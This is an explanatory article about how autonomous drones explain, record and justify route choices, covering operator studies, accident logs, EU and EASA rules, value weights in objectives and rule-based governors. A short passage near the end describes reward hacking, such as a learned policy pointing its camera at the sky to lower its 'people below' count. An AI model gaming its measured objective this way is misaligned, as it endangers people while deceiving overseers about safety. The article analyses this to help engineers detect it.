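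It is reasonable to ask for help with a difficult choice, but a choice that looks easy can still be wrong. With the old map that doesn't show the festival, the river would look like a simple choice, and the operator would have no reason to open an explanation. Experienced people may also skip explanations. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* reports that experts seldom requested them, mainly because they felt short of time. When they did, it was usually because the software disagreed with their own first decision, a reason that an operator who hasn't yet formed a view would not have.

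### Questions in plain language

A chat window lets operators ask for what they want to know instead of searching for it in charts. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares a chat window with a dashboard. The software in the study monitors a drone's network traffic and movements for signs of an attack, such as false messages or a flood of traffic that blocks the link. The explanations therefore concern alerts about attacks rather than the drone's choice of route, and people studied them after the incident, when they had time to investigate.

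Both interfaces used the same four tools. One showed how each measurement generally affects the software's verdicts. Another gave Shapley values for a single alert, a third searched for counterfactuals, and the last let people alter measurements and see how the verdict changed. On the dashboard, participants opened these tools from a menu. In the chat, a language model matched each question to a tool, ran it and summarised the result in a few sentences.

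The 57 participants all had some experience with AI, and the researchers divided them equally between the dashboard, the chat and a control condition without explanations. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, of which the software had classified 14 correctly and six wrongly. The researchers mixed in wrong verdicts with high confidence and right ones with low confidence, so that the confidence rating gave no easy answer. These are the averages:

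| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the right decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched from a wrong first judgement to the software's right one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both interfaces improved decisions. But the software was right about 14 of the 20 alerts, so someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 70%. Chat users did barely better than that, and dashboard users only slightly better.

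The averages also give a rough estimate of which decisions improved. Assuming participants could only accept or reject each verdict, they accepted about 76% of the right verdicts without explanations and 93% with either interface. They rejected about 30% of the wrong verdicts without explanations, 30% with the dashboard and 20% with the chat. This is the same pattern as in the vehicle-choice experiments, and it was slightly worse with the chat. The dashboard's 30% is consistent with the last row of the table if the dashboard led some people to abandon right first judgements and others to correct wrong ones.

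People rated the chat slightly higher than the dashboard, with 4.10 versus 3.90 for the usefulness and related qualities of its explanations, 3.78 versus 3.68 for understanding, and 4.23 versus 4.20 for trust. These gaps are too small to justify choosing one interface over the other. The last row of the table is more worrying, since people who already had the right answer kept it about one time in nine when they used the chat.

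Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent summary makes a verdict easy to accept and hides its uncertainty, whereas people using the dashboard have to inspect the data themselves. That explanation fits the averages, but the experiment did not test it. They report statistical tests across all three conditions but none comparing only the chat and the dashboard. The test results for reliance also look too strong for 57 people whose scores varied so widely. The averages are a safer guide, though they are still rough with 19 people in each condition.

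A chat is still useful to an engineer after a flight, when there is time for follow-up questions and someone can look up the raw data. During the blood flight, typing a question and reading the reply could easily take longer than the drone takes to cross the street.

### Does experience protect operators?

Most of these participants were students or crowd workers, and a professional might need a different display. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, the seven people with drone experience seemed to follow events better. With short messages, six of them were aware of what both drones were doing. But five accepted a nonexistent person as real, and the group complained about the pace, as the crowd workers did. One pilot with four years' experience wrote that there were "too many events happening at the same time". Seven people are too few for a reliable comparison, but their results give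 no reason to think that pilots can follow a crowded screen.

Experience may change people's attitudes to AI more than their perception. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that students expected AI to affect their work performance more than working controllers did, and were more willing to use it. It also cites earlier research in which experienced users began with less trust in AI and demanded clearer explanations. A sceptical controller might check advice more often, but these results are about opinions, not about which advice people accept. Knowing about AI doesn't guarantee that people will keep a right answer either, since everyone who gave one up in the intrusion experiment had some knowledge of AI.

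A professional operator's main advantage may be knowing things the drone doesn't. Someone who works in the same city every day might know about a festival, for example. To use that knowledge, operators need to see which facts the drone relied on, such as the date of its map, more than they need a longer explanation of how it weighed them.

### A screen for the blood flight

Before the drone commits to a route, its operator could see a single message: "River rather than street: 2 people below instead of 40, 5% charge on arrival instead of 12%." The screen would leave out flight modes and motor settings. Leaving out such operational detail is the best supported of these choices, because the swarm and delivery experiments both found that people struggled with too much of it, although the experiments used small groups or relied on questionnaires. The case for showing the message before the decision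 rests more on COGLE's disappointing result with the alternative than on any direct comparison. Support for comparing the river with the street comes mainly from research into how people ask for explanations.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend at most four pieces of information per explanation, because viewers in their study could correctly report about four details. The blood drone's message already has four numbers. Four is a reasonable starting point, but the researchers tested what people remembered after the video was frozen, and a real operator can look at the screen again.

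A live picture of the river bank should appear next to the message without the operator having to ask. Students did not ask for more information when the stakes were higher, so a designer can't count on operators to request the fact that matters most. The picture should come straight from the camera, rather than from images the drone selected to support its claim. Some crowd workers looked only at the selected images, so they were checking the drone's evidence and not the ground itself. One remarked that these images showed "the person that had been detected".

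The least certain advice is to slow approval deliberately. Nguyen and colleagues propose that, when the software's confidence is low, people should have to match its claim to a trend in the data before they can confirm a response. On the blood flight, the operator might have to tap every group of people visible on the bank before the approve button works. That would take several seconds and use some of the battery, and nobody has yet shown that it catches more errors on a drone. Engineers could test this in a simulator by putting a festival on the bank, leaving it off the drone's map, and counting how many operators send the drone over the crowd with and without the extra step.

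## What must be recorded to explain a decision after an accident?

Suppose the blood drone takes the river route, runs out of charge and comes down on the bank, in the middle of the festival that was missing from its map. An investigator has far more time than the operator did. But by the time she arrives, the wind has changed and the crowd has gone home, so she has to rely on whatever the drone and the control room recorded.

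### Running the decision again

Replaying the decision is the most useful thing an investigator can do with a log. Engineers feed the recorded inputs to the same software and check whether it picks the river again. A record of only the flight path and motor speeds isn't enough for this.

The log must contain the sensor inputs exactly as the software received them, with the time each one arrived. If a camera image reached the model late during the flight, a replay with every image on time might produce a different choice. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model, its settings and its map, because a later update may have changed all three. If the manufacturer keeps the files for these, the log only has to hold a fingerprint of each file (a short code calculated from its contents).

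Some policies choose partly at random. A policy might give the river a 52% chance and the street a 48% chance, then draw a number to pick one. Computers usually calculate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. If the log omits the seed, the replay would send the drone over the street almost half the time. Some networks also carry a memory from one step to the next, so the log has to include that memory's contents at the point where the replay starts.

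The log should also record the score of every route, even those the drone rejected. A replay can recalculate the scores, but investigators need the recorded ones to check that the replay is accurate. Small differences are likely on another chip, because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. These differences wouldn't matter if the river route scored 1.5 and the street route 1, but they could reverse a near tie.

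A policy that turns images directly into motor commands has no rejected routes to record. If engineers want an investigator to be able to find out why a drone didn't take the street, they have to build a drone that compares routes.

Finally, the log should record what the operator's screen showed and when, and what the operator did. If "2 people below" appeared one second before the operator approved the river, the approval is weak evidence that anyone checked the number.

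### How much data is that?

As an example, a drone flies for 15 minutes with one black-and-white camera that takes 30 images a second, each 640 by 480 pixels at one byte per pixel. Its policy is the size of MonoRace's, with 192 neurons, and makes 500 decisions a second. Its planner compares 20 routes every second. Each number other than a pixel takes four bytes.

| Recorded data | Bytes per second | Whole flight |
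|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 307,200 × 30 | 8,294 MB |
| The policy's internal numbers | 192 × 4 × 500 | 346 MB |
| Other sensors (30 numbers) | 30 × 4 × 500 | 54 MB |
| Routes and their scores | 20 × 1,000 | 18 MB |
| Motor commands | 4 × 4 × 500 | 7 MB |
| The operator's screen and actions | 1,000 | 1 MB |

The total is about 8.7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Camera images make up 95% of it. Ordinary video compression would make them much smaller, but it discards detail, so the network would receive different images in the replay and its output might change.

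Keeping uncompressed images from only the last minute would take about 550 megabytes. Those images would help explain a sudden swerve, but not the blood drone's choice of route, which it made several minutes before it fell. A better compromise is to keep uncompressed images from around each route decision and compressed video of everything else.

### What a replay can and cannot show

Once the replay matches the flight, the investigator can change one thing at a time. If she adds the festival to the map and the drone picks the street, the original choice depended on the old map. She can test the message on the operator's screen in the same way. She can also apply attribution methods that were too slow to use in flight.

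But the log holds no images from over the street, so a replay can't show how that flight would have ended. She needs a simulator for that, and its result will be only as accurate as its model of the wind and the battery. The replay also can't recover what the sensors missed, such as how many people stood on the bank if the camera never pointed there.

A match shows that the log contains enough to reproduce the choice, but it doesn't explain the choice. A network could pick the river in every replay without the investigator learning why those images led to that choice. A replay also can't show whether arriving with 5% charge was an acceptable risk.

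### A crash that the logs largely explained

The clearest public example is from March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself at night killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had calculated in the final seconds before the crash.

The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but its response was delayed by one second because Uber had built in a pause to reduce reactions to false alarms.

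Investigators could establish this because Uber's software had separate stages with readable outputs, such as labels and predicted paths, which the car could record. A single network running from camera to brakes might have left investigators with images and thousands of unlabelled numbers.

The software's data also covered only part of the accident. The board found that the probable cause was that the person supervising the car was looking at her phone instead of the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. A camera facing her had recorded where she looked. For a drone, the equivalent evidence would come from the control room, so a recorder on the aircraft would miss it.

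### The ethical black box

Uber was still developing its car and had its own reasons to record so much. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot should carry a recorder, which they called an ethical black box. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, the word "ethical" reflects the view that deploying social robots (robots that interact with people) without a recorder would be irresponsible. In Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes the device as a conceptually very simple data logger, but considers it more or less impossible to investigate robot accidents without one.

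*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists what a social robot's recorder should hold: sensor data, motor commands, sampled joint positions, and the AI's high-level decisions. These records would show what the robot did and what it had decided to do. But the list includes only sampled, compressed camera images, which would often not be enough to replay a drone's decision exactly.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes also recording the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the component that checks its actions against ethical rules. It argues that these records could let an investigator discover exactly why a robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a governor with readable rules, because the log could show that a particular rule ruled out the street. A learned policy's internal states would not be readable in that way.

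The 2017 paper leaves open which data to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. Privacy is difficult for drones because, on the assumptions above, one flight produces 27,000 images, many of which may show bystanders. Blurring their faces would change the network's inputs and could spoil the replay. Encrypting the images and releasing the key only after an accident or near miss would protect people better without altering the evidence.

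*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard, offered as a starting point for discussion. The draft describes a device or software module that securely records a social robot's sensor, motor and control data. It covers near misses as well as accidents, so engineers could learn from a failure before it hurts anyone.

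### Five levels for each audience

The engineering association IEEE takes a broader approach in its standard IEEE 7001-2021. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the standard sets five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each group of people it covers. The draft of the standard, P7001, named five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

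Because each group has its own scale, a drone could reach a high level for investigators and a low one for bystanders. This is sensible because a pedestrian couldn't make use of an 8.7-gigabyte log. According to IEEE, investigators need to trace the internal processes that may have led to an accident.

Winfield and colleagues designed the draft's transparency levels to be measurable and testable. A tester can easily confirm that a drone records a reason for every choice of route, but a high transparency level would not by itself show that the recorded reasons actually determined the route.

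### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation authorities want much of this evidence before an aircraft flies. Ordinary certification rules were not written for neural networks. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* notes that the specifications it considered do not adequately cover explainability.

EASA's 2024 guidance requires different kinds of explanation for different audiences. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need to understand how the model produces its outputs, and the manufacturer has to provide a way to record the data needed after a flight to explain the model's behaviour. Users need explanations that are clear, relevant to their task and early enough to act on.

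EASA began turning this guidance into rules in November 2025, when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as its response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover levels 1 and 2 of the agency's scale. A drone that flies with little or no human oversight is at level 3, so this first proposal does not cover it. The article also reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each field of aviation.

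EASA's June 2026 draft on reinforcement learning is more relevant to the racing drones described earlier. Both texts are consultation drafts, so manufacturers can use them to prepare but cannot yet treat them as settled law.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, give users enough information to interpret their outputs, and allow human oversight. All three would help an accident investigator, but the act does not impose them directly on a drone's flight software.

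To be high-risk as part of a product, an AI system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the first condition with examples from farming. Software on a drone that forecasts crop yields is not normally a safety component. Software that decides where to spray chemicals can be one, even if its purpose is to save chemicals, because a failure could endanger people nearby. By the same test, the blood drone's route planner would probably be a safety component.

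The EU AI Act's *Annex I* lists safety laws in two sections, and only products covered by Section A face the act's full requirements. Civil aviation law is in Section B, and is included only for unmanned aircraft and their parts and remote-control equipment. For products covered by Section B, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, leaves in force little more than the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and the articles that amend other laws or deal with later reviews and dates.

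The high-risk requirements reach drones through one of those articles, the EU AI Act's *Article 108*. When the European Commission writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components, the requirements "shall be taken into account". The article has applied since 27 July 2026 and covers six provisions of aviation law. One of them, Article 57, is already a legal basis for Commission rules on drones and the units that control and monitor them. The July amendment added the same duty to seven more provisions, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out.

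The phrase "taken into account" lets the Commission adapt logging and explanation requirements to aviation, which may produce better rules than a general law would. It also allows delay, because Article 108 sets no date by which drone rules must reflect the act's high-risk requirements, which apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028. By contrast, for machinery, which the amendment also moved to Section B, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

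The limited treatment covers only systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. If a drone carries software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, that software can be high-risk under a separate list based on use. The full requirements for systems on that list apply from 2 December 2027. The law could therefore set stricter logging requirements for the drone's facial recognition than for its flight decisions.

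The act does not cover military drones. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the exclusion for AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The act therefore requires no log from an armed drone, although who is responsible for its decisions is an especially serious question. If a manufacturer sold the blood drone to both hospitals and an army, the word "exclusively" means that the army's purchases would not exempt the hospitals' drones.

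## How can values be written into a drone's objective?

A complete log of the blood flight would record that the river scored 1.5 and the street scored 1, but not whether that half-point difference justified keeping a patient waiting. That depends on how the engineers scored time, energy and people before the flight.

The usual method is a weighted sum. Engineers give each value its own score, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. For the blood drone, with a weight w on the risk to people, the formula is

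total = time + energy + w × people below

The street scores 10 on time, −2 on energy and −7 on people, so its total is 8 − 7w. The river scores 6, −4 and −0.5, so its total is 2 − 0.5w. The river has the higher total when 6.5w is greater than 6, which is when w is above about 0.92.

| w | Street | River | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.75 | Street |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.55 | Street |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | River |
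| 2 | −6 | 1 | River |

Setting the weight w to 1 trades the patient's time against the number of people the drone flies over, even though the value looks neutral. The river route loses 4 points for taking three minutes longer than the street route and gains 6.5 for passing over 38 fewer people. The formula therefore values one minute of the patient's time about as highly as keeping eight people out from under the drone. Few engineers would write that trade-off into a specification, though they might well choose a weight of 1, which has the same effect.

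Weights also make sense only for the units they were chosen for. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two car routes. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and 2.0 of fuel, and the highway takes 2.1 and 1.2. A driver who gives time twice the weight of fuel gets totals of 5.6 for the city and 5.4 for the highway, and so chooses the highway, which has the lower total but is slower. If the times are in hours and someone converts them to minutes without changing the weights, the totals become 218 and 253.2, and the driver chooses the city route.

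### Who sets w?

In practice, the programmer often decides how many points each outcome is worth. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical delivery drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay and not 50. They cite a survey of research on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranged from 10 points to 1,000, and an experiment in which experts needed an average of four attempts to write a working reward for a grid of just 16 squares.

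Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, describe a more public process. A system's owner, builder and users each have their own interests, so they first agree on a list of labels such as "safety" or "efficiency". They then turn each label into measurable quantities, such as the number and severity of accidents, and set scores and targets for them. For the blood drone, "safety" might become the expected number of injuries on the ground per million flights.

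This process makes clear who agreed to the value of w, but it can't calculate that value. With drones, it is hard to decide whom to invite. Noriega and Plaza count residents among the users of a city's traffic system, but a pedestrian under a delivery drone isn't using it, so she has a say only if somebody decides to include her.

### A policy with adjustable priorities

If people can't agree on one weight, engineers could train a drone to work with many different weights. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each objective its own reward, which keeps the trade-off between them explicit. *Interpretable group gated priority traces for scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the study of simulated flights over Manhattan, uses a version of this method to train a single policy for a range of priorities.

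Before each training flight, the software drew a random weight between zero and one for speed and gave the remainder to staying within signal coverage. The policy received both weights among its inputs, so it could learn a different behaviour for each setting. In principle, an operator could then change the priority before take-off without retraining anything. The main rewards were:

| Event | Reward |
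|---|---|
| Progress towards the target | 100 × the share of the starting distance covered |
| Each step of flight | −0.01 × speed weight |
| Each step outside signal coverage | −0.01 × coverage weight |
| Reaching the target and staying there briefly | +10 |
| Hitting a building or the boundary | −10 |
| Avoiding a zone of strong wind | +10 |

The simulated drone flew between targets at the corners of a map 3,000 feet across, below a ceiling of 200 feet, in wind that changed at intervals. The researchers trained its network with and without the gates, which show how heavily the network weights each group of inputs. The plain network's success rate settled above 95% after about 7,000 flights. The main version with gates needed about 12,000, but it ended with roughly the same reward.

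An operator can adjust only the trade-off between speed and signal coverage. The penalty for a collision stays at 10 points at every setting. With all the weight on speed, that equals the penalty for 1,000 steps of delay, although a crash also ends the flight and forfeits any further reward. The study doesn't compare flights at different settings, so it doesn't show how much changing the priorities would alter the route.

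The gates usually gave the largest share to information about the target and the smallest to the drone's own speed, but all seven shares stayed between about 12% and 17%. The wind gate followed changes in the wind more closely than the wind's strength. Its mismatch with the wind data was 39% lower when the researchers compared it with the change in wind over one second instead of with wind strength. For distance to obstacles, the same switch lowered the mismatch by 19%. A supervisor might therefore see the wind gate rise as a gust begins and drop back while the wind is still blowing hard.

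Reading much more into the gates would be risky. The wind and obstacle gates rose and fell almost together (a correlation of 0.95), so a supervisor can't tell from a rise in one which of the two the drone is responding to. The study treats these patterns as associations, not causes. The network also receives every input along a second path that bypasses the gates, so a low gate doesn't prove that the policy ignored the input. Separate predictions of each reward would show how the drone traded speed against coverage, but the gates don't, because they rank sensor readings, not values.

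### Who carries the risk?

A single score for "people below" leaves out how the risk is spread among them. Suppose option A exposes one person to a 1 in 10,000 risk of injury, and option B exposes 50 people to a risk of 3 in a million each. The expected number of injuries per flight is 0.0001 for A and 0.00015 for B. A drone that minimises total risk would choose A, but one that minimises the highest individual risk would choose B, where each person faces 3% of the risk that the one person faces in A.

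The case for A is that fewer people get hurt. The case for B gets stronger when flights repeat. If the drone flies over the same house 1,000 times, the person in option A has a nearly 10% chance of being hurt, while each person in option B has a chance of about 0.3%. Someone who lives under the route with the lowest total risk could reasonably object that the total is low only because she bears all of it.

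*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner for cars that takes both concerns into account. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, calculates the risk to every road user on each one, and picks the path with the lowest penalty score. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from zero to one. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go.

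A formula fitted to US crash records estimates the harm from the speeds and masses of the two parties and the angle and area of impact, with separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The masses matter a great deal. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres a second and the car's by about 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, gender and damage to property.

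The planner then combines four principles:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

- Average risk is the total risk divided by the number of road users.
- Inequality is the average difference between the risks of any two of them.
- Worst harm is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility is a discount on the risk to people who create the danger themselves.

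In the invented case, with all 51 people counted under both options, A has the lower average risk and B has the lower inequality. If the formula had only those two terms, A would win only if average risk had almost four times the weight of inequality. The worst-harm term wouldn't help to decide, because it ignores how likely each person is to be hit, and a falling drone would do much the same harm to anyone it hit. So the planner's "priority for the worst-off" is a different principle from minimising the worst individual risk.

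The responsibility discount is meant for cases such as a pedestrian who runs in front of the car because she knows it will stop. The planner works out the area each person could physically and legally reach, and a collision outside that area can count as the person's own responsibility. The discount then reduces how much of that person's risk is counted, but never to zero. It must use the same averaging as the first term, or the planner could improve its result by putting a careless person in more danger. People under a drone have usually done nothing to create the risk, so the discount would rarely apply to them.

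A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind the cyclist. The planner uses a path above the limit only if it has no better one, and it then considers only risk, not travel time or comfort. Engineers couldn't copy that rule directly for the blood drone, because a slow flight endangers the patient. They would first have to count the risk from delay alongside the risk to people on the ground.

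Geisslinger and colleagues analysed these principles in 2,000 traffic scenarios. They argue that a planner designed to protect its own passengers can leave weaker road users with more of the risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) raises the related problem that planners often define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. It proposes a planner that can switch to minimising risk from any other road user's perspective. On the blood flight, taking a pedestrian's perspective could change the drone's choice from the street to the river, because coming down in the river would lose the cargo but coming down in the street may hit a pedestrian.

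Both approaches still require someone to set weights. Geisslinger and colleagues allow theirs to be adjusted for different cultures and uses, and say more research is needed on how far such adjustments are acceptable.

### Learning the weights from choices

People find it hard to put a number on a value, but they make trade-offs between values every day, so engineers could try to infer each value's weight from what people do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide this into learning what each value means in a particular setting and learning how much one person cares about each.

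For the meaning of a value, the method uses pairs of examples. An expert looks at two routes and rates how much better one of them serves a single value, such as comfort. The rating y lies between zero and one:

y = e^(score of first route) / (e^(score of first route) + e^(score of second route))

Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. A neural network learns scores that reproduce the ratings. The size of each preference matters because the next step adds the values together. Knowing only that one route is more comfortable isn't enough to work out how much extra travel time would cancel out the difference.

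The method sets the weights using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. The software starts with a trial set of weights, calculates how someone with those weights would act, and compares the result with what the person did. If the person evacuates a building more often than predicted, the software raises the weight of whatever value evacuation serves.

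Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first tested this on simulated firefighters, who balanced good professional practice against saving as many lives as possible, whatever the risk to themselves. The learned weights differed from the true ones by no more than 0.002. In more than 99% of random comparisons, the learned model correctly predicted which of two courses of action a firefighter would prefer.

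They then simulated drivers who considered fuel, comfort and travel time when choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes but were sometimes wrong. One driver gave no weight to fuel, a third to comfort and two-thirds to time, but the method gave fuel 15%, comfort 41% and time 45%. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so the routes alone couldn't show whether the driver wanted to save time or fuel.

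This matters when conditions change. If fast roads stopped saving fuel, the learned weights could send that driver along a slower road to serve a value the driver doesn't have. The same problem arises with drones, because a route along a river is safer for people on the ground and quieter for people at home. To tell the two values apart, engineers would need examples in which safety and quiet conflict, such as a night flight over houses, where roofs protect the residents from the drone but not from its noise.

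The firefighters and drivers were also much easier to learn from than people would be. They acted only on the values in the model, and the software could read their complete policies instead of estimating them from a few observed choices. A real operator may choose a route out of habit or because of a company rule, and this method would record either as a value. Even if it worked perfectly on people, it would only show which trade-offs they make, and many drivers who speed would not want a machine to copy them.

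### Borrowing numbers from established models

Ecologists and doctors already have mathematical models of the things they want to protect. Rigley and colleagues suggest using the output of such a model as the reward, instead of programmers' guesses or people's behaviour.

Their clearest example is a drone that carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. They take the patient's chance of survival from a published formula, where t is the time to defibrillation in minutes:

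survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

The chance is 55% at one minute, 37% at two, 19% at six and 15% at nine. A delay from one minute to two lowers the chance by 18 percentage points, while a delay from nine minutes to ten lowers it by only about one. A fixed penalty of 10 points a minute would treat those delays as equally bad. The formula applies only to defibrillators, so the blood drone would need a different curve, which might be much flatter or steeper.

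Rigley and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks in a simulated grid of 400 squares, with five random layouts for each task. For every layout, they compared one model-based reward with five rewards that a programmer had set and adjusted by hand.

| Task | Model behind the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop aid after a disaster | Predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs | Higher total than the hand-set average in 4 of 5 layouts |
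| Cross a game reserve | Populations of predators and prey | No disturbance to wildlife in any layout, unlike the hand-set rewards |
| Deliver a defibrillator | Survival formula | Better than the hand-set average and equal to the best |

The results for hand-set rewards varied widely with the numbers the programmer chose, which supports the complaint that these numbers are arbitrary. But some hand-set rewards beat the model in the disaster task, and a plain penalty for each step did as well as the survival formula. Only one programmer chose the hand-set rewards, and Rigley and colleagues measured success largely with the same models they had used as rewards, which favors the model-based policies.

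Borrowing a model can also hide a moral choice instead of removing it. The disaster reward multiplies predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs, on the assumption that all three matter equally. Predicted damage costs rise steeply with local economic output, so the formula can favour the richer of two areas with the same population. Someone who thinks aid should go to whoever can least afford the damage would reject that reward, however accurate its predictions. Rigley and colleagues accept that choosing the model still takes human judgement, and they also hand-set the 50-point reward for finishing a flight.

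### Where the numbers fail

All of these methods assume that values fit on a common scale. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and lists objectives that resist comparison among the recurring problems for approaches that judge actions by their outcomes. Philosophers illustrate the difficulty by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone can't decide whether a patient's faster treatment justifies filming people in their gardens. If the two options were exactly equal on one scale, making the flight ten seconds faster would settle the matter. Most people would still be undecided, so the options weren't equal, yet neither was clearly better, and a weighted sum can't represent that relationship.

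The usual reply is that the drone has to take some route. An engineer who refuses to set w but programs the drone to follow the river has made the same choice as someone who set w above 0.92. This is a good argument for stating the trade-off openly, but a weaker one for using a single weight everywhere, because a person can have a firm view about one flight without accepting the same trade-off for every other flight.

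Disagreement is harder to handle. Suppose three residents would set w at 0.5, 0.8 and 2. Their average is 1.1, which sends the drone along the river. A majority vote sends it over the street, because two of the three weights are below 0.92. Calculation cannot determine which rule is right, and Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, therefore treat combining people's values as a problem of social choice, not just optimisation. People may also mean different things by the same value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a society roughly agrees on what each value means, but acknowledge that this assumption may fail in a multicultural society.

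Values also change over time. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of growing concern for the environment, which could leave a system with outdated priorities. Adjustable weights help, provided the new concern is already one of the objectives. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest weights that depend on context, such as favoring speed except in densely populated areas, where sustainability would matter more. People could still read such weights, though someone has to decide where each context begins.

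A badly measured value causes problems even when everyone agrees on the weights, because training rewards whatever raises the score. McKinlay and colleagues report that researchers regularly raise this concern, known as reward hacking. If the blood drone scores "people below" by counting them in its camera image, a learned policy could improve its score by pointing the camera at the sky.

Rigley and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by shifting their disaster and survival rewards below zero, so that the drone wouldn't circle over valuable squares to collect points instead of finishing its flight. The Manhattan study's bonus for avoiding strong wind is as large as its bonus for reaching the target, so a policy might score higher by seeking out strong wind to avoid. The study doesn't report that this happened. Engineers can look for such behaviour in a simulator, where they know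 how many people are really below the drone and can compare that number with the policy's score.

### Rankings and limits

Engineers can avoid a common scale by ranking the objectives. The drone first compares routes on the most important value and considers the next one only if there is a tie. If safety on the ground ranks first, the blood drone takes the river route no matter how much weight anyone gives to time. But it would also take the river route if that route passed over 39 people and the other passed over 40, even if the patient died as a result. Designers can treat small differences as ties, but they then have to decide what counts as small and justify that threshold as much as they had to justify w.

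The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues combines the two methods. It ranks acceptable paths above unacceptable ones, then uses a weighted sum to choose among the paths in the best available group. This seems a sensible compromise for drones, since most people would find it easier to say what level of risk is intolerable than to assign a weight to every small change in risk below that level.

Reinforcement learning has its own version of a limit, called a constrained Markov decision process:

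maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit

Suppose the blood drone's reward covers only time and energy, and its expected penalty from people below may not exceed 3 points. Many training methods start with a low weight on the penalty, raise it while the policy exceeds the limit, and lower it when the policy is under it. The software finds the weight, so people argue about the limit instead, which they can state as a number of injuries.

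However, the limit applies to the average across flights. The street adds 7 points and the river 0.5, so a policy that takes the street on 38% of flights and the river on the rest averages just under 3. This policy also scores higher on time and energy than always taking the river, so the drone would fly over the busy street on more than a third of its trips and still meet its safety limit. A city that wants to keep drones away from crowds altogether needs a hard constraint, which applies to every flight.

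## How can rules forbid an action the learned policy prefers?

Training can make a drone's flights over crowds rare, but a rule that must hold on every flight needs a separate program, because a learned policy has no line of code where an engineer could write "never fly over a crowd". Engineers put this program between the policy and the motors. It passes on, changes or replaces each action the policy selects, regardless of the reward that action would have received.

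Such a layer doesn't have to fly the drone well, so it can be much simpler than the policy. People can read its rules, and for some designs they can prove that the layer follows them.

### A governor for armed drones

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes an early layer of this kind, designed for weapons. The layer is named after the governor that limits a steam engine's speed. When the drone's controller proposes an attack, the ethical governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into short statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark". It then checks these statements against two sets of rules.

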